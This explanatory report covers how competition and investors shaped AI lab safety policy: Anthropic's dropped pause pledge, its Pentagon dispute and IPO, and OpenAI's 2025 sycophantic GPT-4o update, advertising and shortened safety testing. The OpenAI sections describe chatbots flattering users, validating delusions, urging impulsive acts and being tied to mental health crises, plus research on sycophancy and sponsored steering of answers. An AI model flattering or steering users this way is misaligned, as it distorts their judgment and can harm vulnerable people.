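Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

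The difference is clearest for models that could significantly help experts create new biological weapons far deadlier than past pandemics. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its Level 3 safeguards for these models, but it recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal them. That would probably require security near the fourth of the five levels that the research organisation RAND defines.

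Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, and RAND considers its fifth level of security "currently not possible."

Anthropic's argument centered on competition. It writes that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

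Critics think Anthropic abandoned a promise as keeping it became expensive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. An Anthropic insider replies in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments.

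That reply is accurate as far as it goes, but it is also an admission that the original promise was weaker than many people believed. A company that can rewrite its own rule mainly risks its reputation by doing so. There is no sign that investors demanded the change, and nothing comparable to SoftBank's condition for OpenAI has come to light. They may not have needed to, since competition for customers gave Anthropic a similar reason to avoid pausing alone.

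Version 3.0 added some outside scrutiny. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must submit it to external reviewers in certain circumstances. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of one report in October 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Reviewers can embarrass Anthropic in public, which is a real check, but they cannot stop a release.

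Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, was the policy's fourth revision in less than five months.

### What rivals' policies allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves room to respond to competitors. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

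Google DeepMind's clause is broader because it does not require a competitor to release something dangerous first. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's version 3.0 instead sets a minimum that the company expects to meet whatever others do, and commits it to its stricter recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. OpenAI's clause has the most specific conditions for weakening a safeguard, while Anthropic's gives competitors a clearer reason to agree on higher standards. In all three cases, the company itself decides whether its competitors' behaviour justifies a change.

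These clauses can produce a result that none of the companies wants. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help an attacker, and the attacker needs only one. Each company expects the other four to release their models, so it concludes that releasing its own would add almost no danger. Each is right if the others do release theirs, but the attacker then gets a model that all five together could have withheld.

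### Slowing down only together

Anthropic has responded to this problem by calling for coordination. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially for its IPO, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. The company takes a similar position in its prospectus under the name "Pacing the Frontier." Mowshowitz summarizes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if no other company does, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

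The Responsible Scaling Policy makes the safety argument for this position, which is that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. This argument is strongest for a laboratory in the middle of the field. Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world, so it helps set the pace that it says it cannot change. If it slowed down, competitors would have one less reason to hurry, but they might also overtake it, and nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

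Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The Responsible Scaling Policy treats a similar capability as a major danger, with a threshold at models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. Its safety reasoning and its business plan both lead it to keep going, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the safety reasoning influences its decisions.

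### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. AP reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the IPO was the largest on record, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Anthropic may not have received all of this, because the prospectus also allowed existing shareholders to sell. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50 percent above its valuation in the spring, and buyers got a little more than 5 percent of it. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which raised the valuation to roughly $1.75 trillion.

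Those buyers can sell at any time, share in any profits Anthropic distributes, and sue if the prospectus misled them. But they cannot elect a director over the founders' objection, replace the Trust's directors, or force the company to accept a takeover. Big institutional investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, yet they keep buying shares in companies that have them. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from finance professor Jay Ritter.

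Public shareholders still influence Anthropic through the share price. The company needs valuable shares to attract staff and to raise more money cheaply. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December, according to Fortune, so employees' wealth can now change greatly in a few days. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. The special shares let it ignore impatient investors in a vote, but a low share price would still make hiring and fundraising harder.

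### Whether commercial success buys influence over safety

Anthropic argues that someone will build very powerful AI, and that careful developers should be at the frontier, where they can study the strongest models and set an example. Its best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted frameworks broadly similar to its original Responsible Scaling Policy, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require them. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, gives Anthropic credit for this.

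Anthropic was not the only influence on other companies' safety policies, since the British government had asked leading laboratories to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic was also a small fraction of its present size when it published its own policy. It probably needed a frontier model for competitors to take it seriously, but it did not need $141 billion. The frameworks that spread also included escape clauses, so although they show that Anthropic could influence what other companies wrote down and, in some cases, which filters they built, they do not show that it could persuade any company to give up a profitable model.

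Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks the argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). Soares is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argues that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*." Soares says Anthropic's leaders evade plain questions about the danger when they could be warning people about it.

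*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint letter about the listing, goes further and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors. Its signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also founders of competing AI companies. The letter also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its safety pledges, but that does not describe version 3.0, which the company announced with a long explanation.

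Anthropic may be speeding up the race, as critics charge, but the effect is difficult to measure. A strong new model from any laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry, and Anthropic's rapid growth has surely encouraged investors to fund its competitors. But OpenAI, Google and several Chinese laboratories had powerful reasons to compete anyway, so the pace might have been only slightly different without Anthropic.

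Anthropic has accepted some commercial losses for its principles, most visibly in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be both the best available option and "insufficient to meet the moment." On the narrower question of pace, the evidence so far favours the critics. Anthropic has become one of the world's most valuable companies without obtaining an industry agreement to slow down, and it has withdrawn its own promise to pause.

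## Anthropic's investors in the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic's policy took effect without its earlier promise to pause. That same week, the company refused an ultimatum from one of its customers, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The administration responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from the federal government and military contractors. The dispute let outsiders see how investors behaved while a laboratory risked a great deal of revenue over a safeguard.

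### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

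Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. Dario Amodei defended the restrictions to the Pentagon mainly on practical grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address."

The Pentagon's spokesman said the department wanted neither use and noted that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, but he insisted that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported a more practical objection from a senior official, who said that the boundaries of the two categories were unclear and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. That is a reasonable worry for any buyer, although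 the Pentagon had used Claude under these restrictions since 2024 without calling them a security risk.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That label shuts a supplier out of military systems, and the government had previously reserved it for foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

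Amodei refused on 26 February. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes him calling the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

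### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day of the deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply AI for classified work. Sam Altman had defended Anthropic on television that day, and he said OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, described its red lines as "the same as Anthropic's."

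Altman's description of OpenAI's limits may help explain why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as writing that the Pentagon "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement." If OpenAI's limits mostly restate existing law, the government can still decide what the law allows. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold where the law was too weak, and it had rejected the Pentagon's last offer because of "legalese" that it said would let officials disregard the safeguards at will. On this reading, the two companies nominally had the same red lines, but Anthropic's would have restricted the Pentagon more.

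Personal hostility may also have mattered. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote publicly that Amodei "has a God-complex."

Employees of OpenAI and Google had predicted something like this in an open letter. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in." OpenAI did take the work, and the State Department switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. But OpenAI opposed the designation and, according to LaRossa, was trying to get it removed.

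### What investors stood to lose

The Pentagon contract hardly mattered to Anthropic's finances. It was worth at most $200 million over two years. In early March, Anthropic's run rate, the revenue it would earn in a year at its current pace, was about $19 billion, so the contract's annual value was at most about half a percent of that. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) gives the usual figure of roughly 1 percent, which is too high because it compares the full two-year maximum with one year's revenue.

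The designation was far more dangerous if customers read it broadly. Hegseth had said that contractors must stop using Claude in every part of their business, but the formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude "as a direct part of contracts" with the department. Most legal experts thought the law could not support Hegseth's version, according to Fortune (2026).

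In court declarations, Anthropic's executives estimated the possible losses. Reuters summarised the declarations in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, published in The Standard.

| Business at risk | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150m a year |
| All public sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500m a year |
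| The whole company, allowing for customers who read the ban broadly | "Multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 |

Anthropic had a reason to overstate the harm because it was asking a court for relief, but its executives described specific losses. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract. A partner moved a non-military project for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

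Shareholders cared much more about the designation than the contract because the designation put far more of Anthropic's value at risk. The company had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, 20 times its run rate in early March. If that multiple held, losing $100 million a year from the Pentagon would reduce the company's value by roughly $2 billion, while losing $3 billion of business from frightened customers would reduce it by roughly $60 billion. Anthropic also hoped to go public, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned the court that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive.

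Giving in to the Pentagon also had drawbacks. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store the day after the deadline, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. Many of its staff had joined because of its promises about safety, and Axios reported that some of its engineers were already uneasy about military work. An investor who cared only about profit could therefore have argued for either giving in or refusing.

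### What investors did

On 4 March, Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported, citing seven people, that investors were trying to calm the dispute. Investors told Anthropic's executives that they still supported the company and asked for a solution. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted the executives and discussed solutions with other investors. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban on Claude at every Pentagon contractor, which did not necessarily require Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

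Some investors blamed Amodei for antagonising officials instead of cultivating them. "It's an ego and diplomacy problem," one person told Reuters. Others thought Amodei could no longer be seen to surrender, because employees and new customers admired the refusal. Amodei told investors on 3 March that Anthropic would keep working towards a solution with the Pentagon.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed the dispute with Amodei. When it came up in a meeting with Hegseth, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, according to two people whom Albergotti describes as briefed on the meeting. Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic and sold it chips, but it also had its own relationship with the Pentagon, since Claude had first reached classified users through Amazon's cloud. Amazon had more to fear from offending Hegseth than a venture fund would have had, which may explain Jassy's caution.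 Amazon declined to comment.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon to express concern about the designation. Its letter did not name Anthropic. This cautious form of support let Amazon and Nvidia, two of Anthropic's largest backers, object without complaining in their own names.

The investors' silence is weak evidence for the claim in Albergotti's headline that they did not have Anthropic's back. One investor feared that speaking out would inflame the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

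Investors willing to be named disagreed about Anthropic's position. Among the six whom Mathews interviewed, Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with it. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but argued that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital praised Amodei in an Italian newsletter as "a kind of champion of ethics in the AI era."

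These quotations are better evidence of what investors thought than of who had influence. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors besides its largest ones, and the named critics and supporters did not include Amazon, Lightspeed or Iconiq. Reports about those three rely on anonymous sources, and some details came from only one or two people. Sources who talk to reporters during a negotiation may also hope to affect it. The claim that investors urged compromise is credible because Reuters heard it from several people, but nobody has published a message or contract term showing how hard investors pushed.

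None of these accounts describes an investor threatening to withhold money, and Anthropic's share structure gave outsiders little formal power to overrule Amodei.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring its challenge in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here," and that the government was still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model.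 The judge also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems posed a security risk of the kind the law covers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

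Together, the rulings left the narrow ban standing and rejected the broad one. Customers may still act as though the broad ban applied. After the appeal, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

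Even if Anthropic wins the dispute, it might not regain the Pentagon's work. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September, and that officials expected to move the rest by October.

### Growth despite the ban

Anthropic's business grew much faster than the ban could shrink it. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that the company's revenue run rate rose from about $19 billion in early March to more than $65 billion in July. Anthropic may count some sales through cloud partners more generously than its competitors do, it notes, but that could hardly explain a threefold rise in four months. In the spring funding round, less than three months after the designation, investors valued Anthropic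 at more than two and a half times the February figure. The company completed its IPO before the appeal was resolved.

Rao's fear about the cost of raising money therefore did not obviously come true. The feared loss of billions in sales is harder to check, since Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. The company still warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses," although government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

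Anthropic kept the two restrictions through the ultimatum, the ban and the investors' lobbying. Nolan reported that it was still in open conflict with the government over them when it published the prospectus in October. But the restrictions no longer limited most of the Pentagon's classified AI work, which now ran on other companies' models under other terms. Anthropic had earlier given up most of its restrictions to keep the military as a customer, and those concessions drew much less attention.

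### Pressure from the state

Investors were reportedly concerned about the government's threat to Anthropic's other customers. Nothing suggests that they had objected to the two restrictions before Hegseth put a large part of the company's sales at risk. They seem mostly to have passed the government's pressure on to the company.

The government could also do things that no shareholder could: cancel contracts, frighten customers with no connection to the military, and stop sales altogether. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. In its prospectus, Anthropic cited both this episode and the Pentagon dispute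 as examples of how government actions could hurt its business.

Amodei's refusal shows that a chief executive can keep a safeguard even when important investors want a compromise and the company could lose billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if safety required Anthropic to hold back its main product. The direct cost of refusing the Pentagon was about half a percent of revenue, and the refusal won the company admirers, whereas a pause in training would have affected everything it sells. On the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. There is no evidence that the two events were connected, but keeping that promise would probably have cost Anthropic much more than refusing the Pentagon did.

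## How growth targets and advertising shaped ChatGPT

OpenAI depends heavily on ChatGPT's users, most of whom pay nothing. In early 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, about one in eighteen, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). OpenAI therefore wants free users to keep coming back, so that they see advertisements or eventually subscribe.

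### What each kind of payment rewards

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four main sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, advertising, business contracts, and usage-based fees from developers. In a hypothetical case where each answer costs the company two cents to produce, a person whose use doubles from 200 to 400 answers a month would cost it $8 a month instead of $4.

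| Source of revenue | Monthly profit from 200 answers | Monthly profit from 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $16 | $12 |
| Advertising worth three cents an answer | $2 | $4 |
| Fee of five cents an answer | $6 | $12 |
| None (free use without advertising) | −$4 | −$8 |

A subscription gives OpenAI an incentive to retain ChatGPT users, because it earns another $20 for each month a subscriber stays, but each extra answer costs it money. Advertising and usage fees both bring in more revenue when people use ChatGPT more.

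In practice, the differences between these revenue sources are less sharp. A subscriber with a daily habit is probably less likely to cancel, so a subscription business may also encourage frequent use. Advertisers will pay more to appear beside a conversation about hotels than beside one about a bereavement, so advertising revenue depends on the topic as well as the time users spend. Developers pay for every answer, which gives them a reason to drop a model that pads its output.

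Flattery can also cost a company business customers when it makes a product less reliable. If a coding assistant praises a faulty program, the program still fails, and the customer may switch to a competitor. Anthropic has grown quickly by selling mainly to such customers, so a laboratory can grow without maximising the time that consumers spend chatting. The commercial pressure against flattery is weaker for personal advice, because users often cannot tell whether the advice was good.

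### The April 2025 update

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, said this "was controversial at the time" because researchers had cared about whether their demonstrations impressed people, not how many people used them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

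That month OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily).

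A small example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for four-tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the honest answer still does better on the main signal.

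The engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH sounded too eager to keep conversations going and that it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on HH's good measurements over the testers' impressions.

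OpenAI finished releasing HH, a new version of ChatGPT's model, on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI acknowledged more serious problems, such as the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

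OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A few days later, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

Good evidence suggests that OpenAI made an ordinary mistake. It combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, had no test for the problem, and reversed the changes within days. But competition for users helps explain why the mistake took this form, since the company trained the model partly on users' approval and judged it partly by whether they returned.

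The evidence for investor pressure is more indirect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe enormous pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation, and SoftBank had agreed to its conditional investment less than four weeks before the release. But no account describes an investor asking for a more flattering chatbot. Advertising was not the immediate cause either, because ChatGPT carried no adverts until 2026.

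### The return of the growth target

OpenAI withdrew the version even though it had done well with users in tests, which is evidence that the company would not keep every change that raised usage. But the March version it restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

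Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely or unwell.

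In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but some users complained that it was cold.

Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages described the message to the Times.

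This is the clearest evidence of a usage target at OpenAI, and Turley gave competition as the reason for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* traces the pressure to the company's $500 billion valuation. That is plausible, because slower growth would have made that valuation hard to defend, but investors and competitors would both have pushed OpenAI towards the same target. OpenAI is unlikely to have acted in error, because by then it knew about the risks of an overly agreeable chatbot.

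OpenAI had added safeguards, including prompts to take breaks, alerts for parents and searches for conversations about self-harm. That October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Customers could now choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

### Why flattery pays

Experiments suggest that flattery can attract users even when it harms their judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The 2026 version, published in *Science* under the same title, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

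The researchers first tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. On requests for advice, harmful plans and personal disputes, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. For one set of questions, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

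In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unacceptable.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants called the two models "objective" or "fair" about equally often, so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

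Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Their experiments support this only in part, because they had no neutral condition. Participants preferred a model that approved of them to one instructed to condemn them, but this does not show that they would prefer flattery to tactful, balanced advice. The researchers also asked participants about future use but did not measure it.

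OpenAI's A/B test helps with the second problem because it recorded what users did. They returned more often to HH. The complaints after HH's release suggest that obvious flattery can also put people off, so a company that wanted to maximise use would probably aim for subtler flattery, which testers would find harder to notice.

The eleven models also included several that anyone could download, so sycophancy is not limited to companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. Training on human ratings may produce it under any business model. The problem is likely to grow as people use chatbots more for advice. Work has fallen from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of consumer requests to ChatGPT, and advice has overtaken writing, according to OpenAI data reported in October in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026).

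### Advertising arrives

Altman had once called advertising a "last resort," but in January 2026 he confirmed that it was coming and cited the huge cost of running AI systems, according to Storyboard18. In response to competition, he had declared a "code red" on 2 December 2025 and postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*.

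Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, set out the company's advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under these rules, adverts do not influence answers, and ChatGPT labels them and displays them separately. OpenAI does not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. The company also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That promise does not rule out a target for daily users, like the one in Turley's memo.

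OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive subscriptions and business plans have no adverts. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The rules for the test barred adverts near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. If the filters enforcing these rules work, OpenAI pays to run a long conversation with someone in distress but earns no advertising revenue from it.

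OpenAI chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation and, unless users turn this off, their past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. Although such a system can keep advertisers' bids away from the model that writes the answer, OpenAI could still train that model in ways that lead to more conversations about shopping. There is no evidence that it does so.

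NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether OpenAI has tilted an answer towards an advertiser, because they cannot see how it trained the model. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures would not detect bias that users failed to notice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products, and found that a user could defeat the steering with a short request for a table. This is useful for people who suspect a bias, but few will think to try it.

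In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, some users on plans fully funded by adverts are better off than they would be if the platform sold only subscriptions, because advertisers help pay for a more capable service. Users on partly advertised and ad-free plans are worse off. Adverts can also make the assistant less useful if people stop sharing private information with it.

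ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue reached $1 billion in August, $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak, and even a full year at that rate would equal only about 9 percent of the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI projected for 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the advertising platform, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

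That month OpenAI also announced picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and more tools for tracking whether adverts lead to purchases. It said its safeguards help keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI deliberately chose advertising because it needed money. It had committed to buying enormous amounts of compute, and about seventeen in eighteen users paid nothing. Investors surely welcomed a new source of revenue, but OpenAI would have needed one even if none of them had asked. Competition gave it reasons both for and against adverts, which can pay for a better free service but can also drive users to a rival without them.

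### How long testers had

Competition can also shorten the time available for safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week before launching GPT-4o that May, and that some safety staff felt pressured to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

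In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

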